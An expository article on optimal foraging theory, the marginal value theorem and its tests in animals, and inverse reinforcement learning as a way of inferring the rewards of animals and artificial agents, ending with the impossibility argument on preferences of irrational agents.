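# Optimal foraging theory and inferring the goals of AI agents

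## Optimal foraging models and the marginal value theorem

Optimal foraging theory is a set of mathematical models in behavioural ecology, the study of how behaviour contributes to survival and reproduction. The models predict how an animal should search for food if it maximizes some quantity, usually the energy it gains per unit of time. Ecologists have worked on them since the late 1960s. Computer scientists later took up the reverse problem, using the behaviour of an animal or machine to infer what quantity it must be maximizing.

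A standard problem in optimal foraging theory is when a bird eating berries from a bush should leave for another bush some distance away. The bird finds the first berries quickly and the later ones more slowly. If it leaves each bush too early, it spends much of the day flying, and if it leaves too late, it spends much of the day looking for the last few berries. The bird is a forager, an agent that spends time or energy to collect resources. The bush is a patch, a bounded place where returns fall as the forager uses up the resources. The leaving time is how long the bird stays in a bush, and the travel time is how long it spends between bushes, gaining nothing.

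### Decision, currency and constraints

In *Foraging Theory*, Stephens and Krebs (1987) call the three parts of a foraging model the decision, the currency and the constraints. The decision is whatever the forager controls. The currency is the quantity the model assumes the forager maximizes, and the constraints are the limits the model places on what the forager can do or know. For the bird, the decision is how long to stay in each kind of bush, and the usual currency is the long-run average rate of net energy intake. One constraint is that the bird cannot look for new bushes while picking berries.

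The prey model applies this scheme to diet. A forager meets food items one at a time, and each type of item has an energy value $e$, a handling time $h$ (for catching, opening and eating it) and an encounter rate $\lambda$. Suppose type 1 gives more energy per unit of handling time than type 2. A forager that eats only type 1 gains energy at the rate $\lambda_1 e_1/(1+\lambda_1 h_1)$, and it should also take type 2 only if $e_2/h_2$ is higher than that rate. This condition does not depend on $\lambda_2$, so a forager that meets type 1 often enough should ignore type 2, however common type 2 is.

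### Deriving the theorem

Eric Charnov solved the problem of the bird and the bush in a paper of 1976. Let $P_i$ be the fraction of visited patches that belong to type $i$. A forager that stays for a time $T_i$ in a patch of that type takes $g_i(T_i)$ units of energy from it, net of the energy it burns while searching there. Travel to the next patch takes a time $t$ on average and costs $E_T$ units of energy per unit of time. An average round of travelling and feeding therefore brings in $\sum P_i g_i(T_i) - tE_T$ and lasts $t + \sum P_i T_i$. Over many rounds the forager's rate of gain is the ratio of the two:

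$$E = \frac{\sum P_i\, g_i(T_i) - t\,E_T}{t + \sum P_i\, T_i}$$

The forager controls only the leaving times $T_i$. Write $D$ for the denominator, and $g_i'(T_i)$ for the slope of the gain curve at the moment of leaving, which is the rate at which the patch is still yielding food. Differentiating $E$ with respect to one leaving time gives, after some tidying,

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial T_i} = \frac{P_i}{D}\,\bigl(g_i'(T_i) - E\bigr)$$

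The factor in front is always positive, so everything depends on the bracket. As long as the patch yields food faster than the forager's overall average, a longer stay raises that average, in the way that a good exam mark raises a student's mean. Once the patch yields less than the average, a longer stay lowers it. The best leaving time is where the derivative is zero:

$$g_i'(T_i) = E^*$$

Here $E^*$ is the highest long-run rate of gain that the habitat allows. This is the marginal value theorem: a rate-maximizing forager leaves a patch when its current rate of gain falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, travel included. Since $E^*$ is the same for every patch type, the forager should leave all patches at the same rate of gain, which means staying longer in rich ones. Anything that lowers $E^*$, such as longer or more tiring journeys, should lengthen every stay.

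The marginal value theorem assumes that returns from a patch diminish, because a forager would have no reason to leave a patch that never ran down. It also assumes that the forager meets patches at random and in stable proportions, so that leaving one patch doesn't affect what it finds next. Dunning (1988), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, adds that the environment must repeat itself. The forager must also know the averages already and recognize each type of patch on arrival, because a forager that has to learn about patches by sampling them faces a different problem.

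Stephens (1990) points out in the review article *Foraging Theory* that the equation is a condition the best leaving times satisfy. It is commonly misread as a claim that the bird measures its rate of intake, compares it with a remembered average and leaves when the two match. The bird could use any rule of thumb that produces the right leaving times.

For example, suppose every bush has the gain curve $g(T) = 100(1 - e^{-0.1T})$ and travel uses no energy. Each bush then holds 100 units of energy and yields 10 units per minute at the start, and the theorem's condition reduces to $t + T + 10 = 10e^{0.1T}$. If travel takes $t = 5$ minutes, the forager should leave after about $T = 8.6$ minutes, having taken 58 of the 100 units, and its long-run rate is 4.24 units per minute. If travel takes 20 minutes, it should stay for about 15.1 minutes and take 78 units, and its rate drops to 2.22 units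 per minute.

The best time to leave a bush also depends on what the other bushes hold. If the travel time stays at 5 minutes but half the bushes hold only 50 units, the best rate falls to 3.33, and the bird should leave a poor bush after 4.1 minutes and a rich one after 11.0. The bird should stay 2.4 minutes longer in a rich bush than before, even though that bush has not changed, because the alternatives are worse.

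### Tests on birds and other animals

Krebs, Ryan and Charnov published an early test, *Hunting by expectation or optimal foraging* (1974), two years before Charnov's paper. Black-capped chickadees searched a large aviary for small pieces of mealworm hidden in artificial pine cones, with groups of cones serving as patches. Under the rival hypothesis, "hunting by expectation", a bird learns how many prey a patch usually holds and leaves once it has found that many. The birds did not learn to expect a fixed number, even though they met a long run of patches with identical contents, which should have made this easy to learn. They also did not seem to spend a fixed time on each patch, though the data on this were less clear.

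The giving-up time, the interval between a bird's last catch and its departure, did stay constant across all types of patch within one environment. It was shorter in environments where the average capture rate was higher. A bird that leaves soon after its last catch is still catching prey fairly quickly, so the giving-up time is a rough measure of the rate of gain at departure. The theorem predicts both findings.

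R. J. Cowie's 1977 experiment compared how long great tits stayed in a patch with the times predicted by the theorem. The aviary held several patches of equal initial quality, and Cowie varied the time and effort needed to travel between them. The birds stayed longer when travel was harder and took more time, but they also tended to stay longer than predicted. Pierce and Ollason (1987) recount in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time* that Cowie had at first treated the difference in energy use between travelling and searching as negligible. Once Cowie included a difference in the model, its predictions no longer differed significantly from the data.

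When animals departed from the marginal value theorem's predictions, they usually overstayed, meaning they left a patch later than the theorem prescribes. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, collected 26 studies that allowed an exact comparison with the theorem. Animals departed from its predictions in 23 of them. They typically stayed too long in 19 studies, left early in two, and erred in both directions about equally in two. Seven further studies conflicted with the theorem but did not show whether animals stayed too long or left too early.

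The size of the error varies considerably. Bluegill sunfish in ponds stayed between 4 and 157 percent too long on average. Guinea pigs matched the prediction in 12 trials and overstayed in 6, while in one experiment on starlings 11 of 12 birds matched it. Nonacs accepted the original researchers' conclusions without rechecking their calculations, so the individual entries should be treated with some caution. Still, careless measurement should produce errors in both directions, so it is hard to blame for such a consistent tendency to overstay.

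Animals may stay too long partly because they judge time imprecisely and leaving late does less harm than leaving early. In the bush example with a travel time of 5 minutes, staying 40 percent too long reduces the forager's rate of gain by only 3 percent, while leaving 40 percent too early reduces it by 6 percent. This can hardly explain the behavior of the slowest bluegills, however, since staying 157 percent too long at the same bush would reduce the rate by 22 percent.

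Nonacs looked for the cause in two factors the theorem leaves out, predators and the animal's energy reserves. In the simulations, each patch had 20 hiding places with 4, 8 or 12 prey in them. The forager could hold up to 50 units of energy, starved if it ran out, and risked being killed by predators both in patches and between them. Nonacs computed whether it was best to stay or leave for every combination of reserves, remaining prey and danger, and then ran 20,000 simulated foragers under each strategy. Where the goal was survival, foragers that followed the marginal value theorem achieved 21 percent of the fitness of those that followed the best strategy. When Nonacs set the conditions to match the theorem's assumptions, the figure was 98 percent. In every scenario, foragers that followed the best strategy stayed either longer than the theorem prescribes in at least one type of patch,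 or equally long.

The 21 percent figure depends heavily on the baseline simulation's assumption that the predator lies in ambush. Under that assumption, a patch becomes safer the longer nothing has attacked, which is itself a reason to stay. When the danger inside patches was constant, foragers following the theorem reached 78 percent. The simulation may also not apply to many of the animals that overstayed, because they were in laboratories and aviaries. Fear of predators can explain their behaviour only if they kept timing habits in captivity that had evolved in the wild.

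The theorem's directional predictions have held up far better than its quantitative ones. Stephens and Krebs tabulated 125 studies of the patch and prey models and found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits, although Stephens notes that about 64 percent of the studies were not designed as quantitative tests. The prediction that foragers stay longer in a patch when travel between patches takes longer held almost everywhere it had been tested. Stephens knew of two exceptions, one in which travel time had no effect and one in which the effect persisted when it should have disappeared.

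This success shows that foragers behave economically, but it does not alone settle which currency they maximize. Any model in which foragers maximize a rate predicts that they will stay longer in a patch after a longer journey, and Stephens grants that many looser models, in which animals simply favour more food in less time, predict this too. Stephens had once argued for strict rate maximization but retreated to the looser claim.

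### Can a foraging model fail?

Critics of the theory distrust adjustments like Cowie's, which accounted for the energy the birds spent travelling. When an exact prediction fails, a modeller can keep the assumption that the animal maximizes something and change the currency or a constraint until the model fits the data. Pierce and Ollason argue that one can always find, after the fact, a function for which the observed behaviour is optimal. They compare the practice to adding epicycles to circular orbits around the earth, which gave astronomers accurate predictions from a wrong model. They say Cowie should have gone on to measure the energy the birds spent travelling and searching.

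This dispute was part of a broader one about evolutionary explanation. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked what they called the adaptationist programme, the habit of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each as natural selection's solution to some problem. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces beneath the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome on rounded arches produces such spaces, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that some traits are also by-products, and that a biologist who looks only for their purpose will misunderstand why they exist.

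Gould and Lewontin's complaint about method is closer to the foraging dispute. They sum up the practice they object to as "If one adaptive argument fails, try another", and one of their examples is a study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The returning males attacked the dummy, and their own mates, less each time. Barash took the attacks as a defence against cuckoldry, which matters less once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggest that the males may just have recognized the same dummy. Another team repeated the work on eastern bluebirds and found no such behaviour. The team then proposed that replacement mates might be scarcer in that species, so that both results agreed with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin ask what use a theory is if no careful study could contradict it.

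Defenders of foraging models accept that no experiment tests whether animals are optimal in general. John Maynard Smith conceded this in 1978 and said that tests should target specific hypotheses about what a behaviour is for. Stephens and Krebs use this point to answer the critics. They argue that a model with a new currency or constraint is a new hypothesis, with consequences beyond the observation that prompted it. Nonacs and Dill, in *Is satisficing an alternative to optimal foraging theory?*, likewise hold that the approach generates rival hypotheses that experiments can distinguish. In a reply published alongside Pierce and Ollason's paper, Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel thought that the pair had attacked a straw man, but agreed with some of their points about how difficult foraging behaviour is to analyse.

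The bush example illustrates both sides of the argument. Suppose an observer sees a forager stay for 12 minutes, instead of the prescribed 8.6, when the travel time is 5 minutes. A travel cost of 3.74 units of energy per minute would explain this exactly. So would a belief that every journey takes 2.24 times as long as it does, with no travel cost. The observer cannot tell from this stay which explanation is right, which is the critics' point. But if the journey takes 20 minutes, the two explanations predict different stays.

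| Model | Leaving time when travel takes 5 minutes | Leaving time when travel takes 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no travel cost | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Travel costs 3.74 units per minute | 12.0 | 32.0 |
| Forager overestimates travel time 2.24-fold | 12.0 | 20.1 |

Testing a second travel time, or measuring the forager's energy use directly, would therefore show at least one of the revisions to be wrong. A revision counts as a discovery rather than an excuse only if someone goes on to make such a check. Pierce and Ollason have a fair point about Cowie's great tits, because Cowie had not measured the energy use that was added to make the model fit.

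Work on risk gives the defenders a better case. A forager that maximizes its average rate of intake should have no preference between a steady food source and an erratic one with the same average. A forager that instead maximizes its chance of avoiding a shortfall should choose the steady source when its expected intake covers its needs, and the erratic source when it doesn't, because then only a lucky run can provide enough food. Stephens reports that Thomas Caraco and colleagues found this reversal in yellow-eyed juncos in 1980. Juncos that were getting enough food to hold their weight preferred the certain option, and underfed juncos preferred the variable one. The result is evidence that the juncos were not maximizing their average rate of intake. It does not test the assumption that the birds maximize something, which both models share and which was Gould and Lewontin's real target.

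## From bee foraging to inverse reinforcement learning

Caraco and colleagues began with two currencies and checked which one fitted the juncos' choices. McFarland (1977), in *Decision making in animals*, had already considered how an animal should decide when to feed, court or sleep if it is to survive and reproduce. A biologist can work out the best strategy mathematically and compare it with what the animal does. If the two differ, the animal may be doing badly, or the biologist may be wrong about what it is trying to achieve, in which case its behaviour is evidence about the currency.

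### What honeybees maximize

A honeybee carries nectar home in its crop, an expandable pouch in front of the stomach. Bees often fly home with the crop only partly full, even from a source that is not running out. Under the marginal value theorem, a forager that maximizes its rate of gain has no reason to leave such a source. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, showed that models could predict partial loads once they included the energy a bee burns in carrying nectar. The fit still depended on the currency, the quantity the bee was assumed to maximize. As Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986) summarize in *Central-place foraging in honey bees*, net energy gained per unit of time gave predictions significantly different from the bees' behaviour, while energetic efficiency, the energy gained divided by the energy spent,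 fitted it.

The two currencies can predict different behavior, as an invented example shows. Suppose each flower holds 10 units of energy and takes 10 seconds to empty. Visiting a flower uses 1 unit, plus 0.05 units for each flower's worth of nectar already in the crop. The round-trip flight takes 100 seconds and uses 20 units, and the crop holds the nectar of 50 flowers. A bee that maximizes net energy per second should fill its crop, because it then gains 0.61 units per second, compared with 0.56 if it stops after 28 flowers. A bee that maximizes efficiency should stop after 28 flowers, because it then collects 4.19 units for each unit it uses, compared with 3.81 with a full crop.

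Later work on foraging bees usually assumed that bees maximize efficiency, according to Higginson and Gilbert (2004), though researchers typically regarded the rate of gain as important too. Measurements in *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* showed that, for the same weight in the crop, a bee's metabolic rate was higher when the food source was more rewarding. If the load does not determine how much energy foraging takes, the original argument for efficiency loses much of its support. Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016), in *Honeybee economics*, measured energy use and energy gain together and found that the bees' strategy depended on how freely the sugar solution flowed. When the flow was unlimited, the bees spent energy rather than saving it. A bee may therefore have no single currency for all conditions, and the currency a biologist infers depends on how much energy the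 biologist assumes foraging takes.

### A model bee with a ready-made reward

Leslie Real investigated the currency differently, by testing whether bumblebees prefer a constant reward to a variable one with the same average. *Animal Choice Behavior and the Evolution of Cognitive Architecture* (Real, 1991) describes an enclosure with 100 blue and 100 yellow cardboard flowers scattered at random. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of artificial nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest held none, so both colours averaged 2 microlitres. Five bees, each visiting about 40 flowers at a time, made 84 percent of their visits to blue. When Real made yellow constant and blue variable, visits to blue fell to 23 percent.

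The bees still preferred the constant colour, though only by 62 percent to 38, when the erratic flowers held either 5 microlitres or 0.5, so they were not simply avoiding empty flowers. In another experiment, Real made bees indifferent between the colours by raising the average yield of the erratic one. Real regards the evidence from Caraco's juncos as weaker, because that experiment confounded the variability of the food with the time and rate of its delivery.

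An economist would usually explain such choices with a utility function, a curve that converts an amount of something into its value to the chooser, and would infer the curve from the choices themselves. Real and Lawrence Harder instead derived theirs from the bee's weight, its flying time between flowers and its drinking speed. Their curve rises more slowly as the volume of nectar grows, because more nectar takes longer to drink. Any curve of that shape favours the constant flower. If value grew as the square root of volume, for instance, a blue flower would be worth 1.41 and a yellow one 0.82 on average. With 5 and 0.5 microlitres, the yellow average rises to 1.22, so the bees' preference for blue should weaken, and the experiment found that it did.

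Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, built a model bee that learned this preference. They based it on a neuron in the honeybee brain that fires in response to sugar and has connections throughout the brain. The model bee keeps a prediction $w$ of the reward from each colour. After drinking from a flower that gives reward $r$, it corrects the prediction for that colour by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

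$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - w_{\text{old}})$$

It then chooses its next flower at random, with odds that favour the higher prediction. The probability of choosing yellow is

$$q_Y = \frac{e^{\mu w_Y}}{e^{\mu w_B} + e^{\mu w_Y}}$$

where $w_Y$ and $w_B$ are the predictions for yellow and blue, and a larger $\mu$ makes the bee more likely to pick the colour it rates higher. Suppose the bee expects 0.5 from both colours and lands on an empty yellow flower. With $\alpha = 0.9$, its prediction for yellow drops to 0.05. With $\mu = 4$, its chance of choosing yellow next falls from 50 to 14 percent.

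The model matched the real bees best with $\alpha = 0.9$, which means that its estimate for each colour depends almost entirely on the last flower of that colour. The model bee made 83 percent of its visits to blue, and 20 percent after the colours changed roles, close to the figures for real bees. But the modellers chose the reward $r$ themselves, making it a function of nectar volume that levels off as the volume grows, and cited Harder and Real's mechanical argument for it. The close match is therefore weak evidence for that curve, especially as a bee with so short a memory would tend to avoid the erratic flower even if its reward were proportional to the nectar.

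### The reward as the unknown

The model bee is an early example of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much total reward as it can over time. A reward function assigns a numerical reward to each state or action. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for what to do in each state. Researchers normally choose the reward function and let the agent find a policy.

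In a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), Stuart Russell proposed inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behavior, and named this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Russell use bees to explain the motive in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Models of bee foraging assumed that the reward was a simple function of nectar. But a real bee may weigh nectar against flight time and the risk from wind and predators, and nobody can say in advance how much each should count. Researchers therefore have to learn an animal's reward function by observation.

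This formulation takes up to three inputs: a record of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, a record of its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if one is available. Sensory inputs can matter because a bee that lands next to a spider it cannot see reveals nothing about its attitude to spiders. The output is the reward function the agent is maximizing.

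The honeybee question fits this scheme. In the example above, the bee that maximizes net energy per second makes the same trips as a bee that maximizes energy gained minus energy spent, minus 0.61 for every second. The efficient bee behaves as if it maximized energy gained minus 4.19 times energy spent, with no penalty for time. The two currencies therefore amount to different weights on time and energy spent. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues compared two settings of those weights, whereas inverse reinforcement learning is meant to search over all of them.

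Russell also had machines in mind. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit him with observing that a reward function transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. A slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless even though the preferences behind it still apply. An engineer who cannot write down what counts as good driving could infer a reward function from a skilled driver's behavior and train a machine on that. Economists had meanwhile developed methods for estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently arrived at much the same mathematics.

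### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They treat the agent's world as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. In the simplest version each state has a fixed reward, and the observer knows the whole policy. Suppose the agent always takes action $a_1$. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the observer can relabel the actions so that $a_1$ means "whatever the agent does here". The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

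$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

$R$ is the list of rewards, one for each state. The table $P_{a_1}$ gives, in row $i$ and column $j$, the probability that action $a_1$ leads from state $i$ to state $j$, and $P_a$ is the corresponding table for action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by it once for each step of delay. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged.

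The expression $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ equals $R + \gamma P_{a_1}R + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2R + \dots$, the reward now plus the discounted reward expected at each later step. This is the long-run value of starting in each state and always taking $a_1$. Multiplying by $P_{a_1} - P_a$ compares the expected value after one step of $a_1$ with that after one step of $a$. The reward in the present state is the same either way, so it cancels out. The condition therefore means that the agent could never gain by departing from its policy for a single step, which is enough to make the policy optimal in a Markov decision process.

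If a bee can go to clover or thistle at every step and always goes to clover, the condition reduces to $R_C \ge R_T$, meaning that clover must be at least as rewarding as thistle. Rewards of 1 for clover and 0 for thistle satisfy this, as do 100 and 99, or −1 and −5.

Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy the condition, because when $R = 0$ the left side is zero whatever the probabilities are, and the inequality allows zero. If a bee gets no reward in any state, every policy is optimal, including the one it follows. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states. This zero-reward problem is the extreme case of what Ng and Russell call degeneracy, the existence of a large set of reward functions that all make the observed policy optimal.

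Pierce and Ollason complained that some function will always fit the observed behaviour, but sometimes the only functions that fit make every behaviour equally good. Suppose the bee stays on whichever plant it starts on, although in the model switching takes no effort. Staying on clover is optimal only if its reward, $R_C$, is at least the reward for thistle, $R_T$. Staying on thistle requires the reverse, so the rewards must be equal, and any other behaviour would do just as well. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate such problems from those where some reward makes the observed policy strictly better than the alternatives. An observer who finds no such reward has learned that the model is missing something, perhaps the effort of flying.

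When many reward functions fit the observed policy, Ng and Russell choose the one with the largest total margin. The margin in each state is the value of the observed action minus the value of the next-best action, and the total is the sum over all states. They cap the size of each reward, since otherwise multiplying all the rewards by ten would multiply the total margin by ten. They also subtract a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, which favours simple functions that are zero in most states. The resulting problem can be solved efficiently by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear limits.

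For the clover bee, with rewards capped between −1 and 1 and a penalty weight $k$, the quantity to maximize is

$$2(R_C - R_T) - k\,(|R_C| + |R_T|)$$

If $k$ is below 2, the method assigns a reward of 1 to clover and −1 to thistle. If $k$ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and both rewards are zero, the solution the method was meant to avoid. The bee's flights show only that it likes clover at least as much as thistle. The conclusion that it finds thistle unpleasant comes from the margin rule. Ng and Russell present their criteria as natural heuristics, which don't guarantee that the selected reward is the animal's actual one.

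Ng and Russell's paper also covers very large sets of states, for which it builds the reward from a weighted sum of features. It then covers the more realistic case in which the observer has only a limited record of behaviour. Such records caused problems for the margin rule. Rawat and Rust report that Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that the rule treats the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative, although real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor. Later methods mostly assume that the agent takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one, much like Montague's model bee. They then find the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. Bayesian versions start with a probability for each candidate reward function and update it on the evidence, so the result shows how much uncertainty remains.

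### Worms, guppies and mice

Biologists have since used these methods on animals. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) studied the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which remembers the temperature it grew up at. Worms raised with food seek that temperature, and starved worms avoid it. The rewards inferred for fed worms depended on both the temperature and how fast it was changing, while those for starved worms depended on temperature alone. Recording only where the worms ended up would not have revealed this difference.

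Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, asked what guppies care about when they move as a group. They used film of 26 groups of ten fish, released in one corner of a tank with a shaded shelter in the opposite corner. They described each fish's state with two angles, one between its heading and the group's average heading, and the other between its heading and the direction of the shelter. The fish behaved as if keeping in line with the group mattered more to them than pointing towards the shelter. This result changed little when the researchers changed their assumption about how a fish would turn if it had no preferences. They also tested the method on simulated animals with known preferences and recovered those preferences fairly well.

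The finer detail of the guppy result is less convincing. The fish appeared to prefer keeping the shelter 35 to 55 degrees to their right, but this was probably a habit of movement in one tank rather than a preference. Many of them first crossed the tank to the left and then had to turn right to reach the shelter. The states also did not include distance to the shelter, so the model could not represent a fish that cared more about shelter as it got closer.

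Animals' goals also change, which a single fixed reward function cannot capture. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, allow the reward to switch or to drift with experience. They identified a small set of objectives that mice switched between while hunting crickets, and traced how the inferred rewards changed as mice learned a labyrinth with cues. Allowing rewards to change makes it easier to fit almost any behaviour, so it matters that the models also predicted actions that were not used to fit them. The models could also generate long stretches of behaviour that resembled the animals' own. This is good evidence that the models capture regularities in what the mice do, but weaker evidence about what the mice want, because a model that merely imitated them might predict the same actions.

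Researchers often narrow the possible rewards by deciding beforehand what an animal could value. In *MA-UITD* (2026), pairs of mice had to reach the same zone to earn a reward, and one mouse in each pair came to lead while the other followed. A mouse's internal reward could depend on anything in the task, so the researchers allowed it to depend only on the two mice's positions and the distance between them. The inferred reward rose steeply for followers when the mice were close together, and much less steeply for leaders. This plausibly explains why the followers followed, but the researchers had already chosen distance as one of the few things the mice could value.

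Real could check the bees' utility curve against evidence other than their choices, and brain recordings may allow a similar check for mice. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers inferred rewards from the movements of mice exploring an arena with no explicit reward, then compared them with recorded levels of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. The correlation between average inferred reward and average dopamine was about 0.3, so the inferred rewards are somewhat related to a signal in the brain but leave about nine tenths of the variation in dopamine unexplained.

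## What behaviour reveals about an agent's goal

Researchers can check an inferred reward function only by comparing it with the real one, which nobody knows for a mouse. Invented foragers avoid this problem because their reward functions are known. Suppose that, in the earlier bush example with a travel time of 5 minutes, an observer sees a forager leave after 15.1 minutes instead of the prescribed 8.6.

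The forager may be maximizing its rate of gain but mistakenly believe that the journey takes 20 minutes. It may know the travel time but use about 33 units of energy on every trip, whatever the distance. Or it may be impatient, so that a unit of energy loses about 20 percent of its value for each minute of delay. A false belief, a fixed energy use per trip and a discount factor can all produce the same leaving time. This is a problem of identifiability, because the available observations aren't enough to single out one explanation.

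As before, the observer can distinguish the explanations by testing a second travel time. Suppose the observer moves the bushes 10 minutes apart. The mistaken forager still expects a 20-minute journey, so it still leaves after 15.1 minutes. The forager that counts travel against its gains leaves after about 17.2 minutes, and the impatient one after about 26.5.

It does so only if the observer is right about how the mistaken forager's belief responds to the change. A forager that always expects journeys to take four times as long as they do would leave after 19.4 minutes, while one that had learned the new travel time would leave after 11.5 minutes.

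Ecologists who study diving animals have used the same reasoning to infer the environment instead of the goal. They assume that an animal dives optimally and use its dives to estimate how much food a patch holds. Fayet and Houston, in *A critical evaluation of the index of patch quality*, warn that the estimate depends on the gain function the ecologist assumes, and find little evidence to justify using the index in general.

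### Artificial foragers with a known reward

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents to forage, using a reward the researchers had set. Each agent moved around a simulated flat world containing two patches. Its reward was highest on its first step in a patch and fell by about 1 percent with each further step. Entering one patch restored the other to its full value. Steps outside the patches brought no reward or penalty. The researchers trained three agents with each of four discount factors, then tested all 12 at travel distances of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres between patches.

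As the marginal value theorem predicts, the agents stayed longer when the patches were farther apart, by 9.6 steps for each extra metre. They also overstayed by 15.8 steps on average, as many animals do. An observer who knew only the theorem might have concluded that the agents disliked travelling, although their reward did not penalize it.

The theorem assumes that a forager values later rewards as much as immediate ones, but these agents discounted later rewards. Leaving a patch means giving up a small reward now for a larger one after the journey, so discounting favours staying. When Wispinski and colleagues included each agent's discount factor in the calculation, the average error fell to 0.9 steps, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.74).

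That average understates the agents' errors, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Even after accounting for discounting, the agents stayed too long at 6 and 8 metres and left too early at 12, so they adjusted to distance less than they should have. Discounting explains most of their overall tendency to overstay, but something else, perhaps incomplete learning, must explain why they adjusted too little.

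In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) gave the same reward to three agents that learned in different ways. DreamerV2 learns a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to its actions, and improves its policy using experience simulated with that model. The other two, PPO and R2D2, are model-free: they learn which actions lead to reward without learning to make such predictions. The agents foraged in a two-dimensional game with two patches, placed 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart.

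DreamerV2 left patches at close to the times the theorem predicts, though it tended to stay slightly too long. PPO stayed far too long at every distance between patches, and stayed longest when they were closest together, which is when it should have left soonest. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task. An observer who assumed PPO was behaving optimally would have inferred the wrong reward, because PPO was pursuing the same reward as DreamerV2 but performing poorly.

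Fonseca and colleagues attribute DreamerV2's success entirely to its world model, but their experiment is too small to support this. They ran each algorithm three times without tuning its settings, and tested the best policy each had found. With R2D2 excluded, the comparison is between one agent with a world model and one without, and the two differ in many other ways. The agents that Wispinski and colleagues trained were also model-free, yet they came close to the optimal leaving times when the optimum was calculated with discounting. Those agents had 120 million steps of training, compared with 1.5 million in Fonseca and colleagues' experiment. An agent can evidently learn to forage without a world model, though having one may well help it learn from less experience.

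### Risk aversion without a taste for safety

The way an agent learns can also make it seem to have a preference that isn't in its reward. Real's bumblebees avoided flowers with erratic nectar, and Montague and colleagues reproduced this with a model bee whose reward levelled off as the volume of nectar grew. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (2002), Niv, Joel and colleagues instead gave simulated bees a reward equal to the amount of nectar. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, bred the bees' learning rules over 500 generations, choosing parents according to how much nectar they collected.

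The researchers then offered the bees blue flowers that always held 0.5 microlitres and yellow flowers, half of which held 1 microlitre and half none. The bees clearly preferred blue, although both colours averaged the same amount. Bees bred in a world without flowers whose nectar varied also preferred the constant flowers when they first encountered variable ones.

A simplified bee shows how this happens. Suppose it expects each colour to provide whatever it last found there, and chooses by the formula in Montague's model with $\mu = 4$. After an empty yellow flower, it expects 0 from yellow and 0.5 from blue, so it chooses yellow only 12 percent of the time. This low expectation can last for many visits, because the bee corrects it only by trying yellow again. After a full yellow flower, it chooses yellow 88 percent of the time and soon finds an empty one. The bee therefore spends most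 of its time expecting nothing from yellow, and makes only 21 percent of its visits there. Niv and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how a bee chooses, it will be somewhat averse to the erratic flower at any learning rate above zero, and more averse at higher rates.

An economist who inferred a utility curve from these visits would conclude that it levels off, even though the simplified bee's reward does not. A further experiment could distinguish this bee from one whose reward does level off by letting each see what a yellow flower held even when it chose blue. The simplified bee would then correct its low estimates as quickly as its high ones and split its visits equally, while the other bee would still prefer blue.

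### The impossibility argument

All these explanations assume that the forager is trying to do well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't assume this. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which stands for everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

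Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and follows that policy. A bird that wants energy and plans well also behaves exactly like a bird that wants to lose energy and always chooses the worst action for that purpose. Changing the travel time would not help an observer tell them apart, because both birds would still do the same thing.

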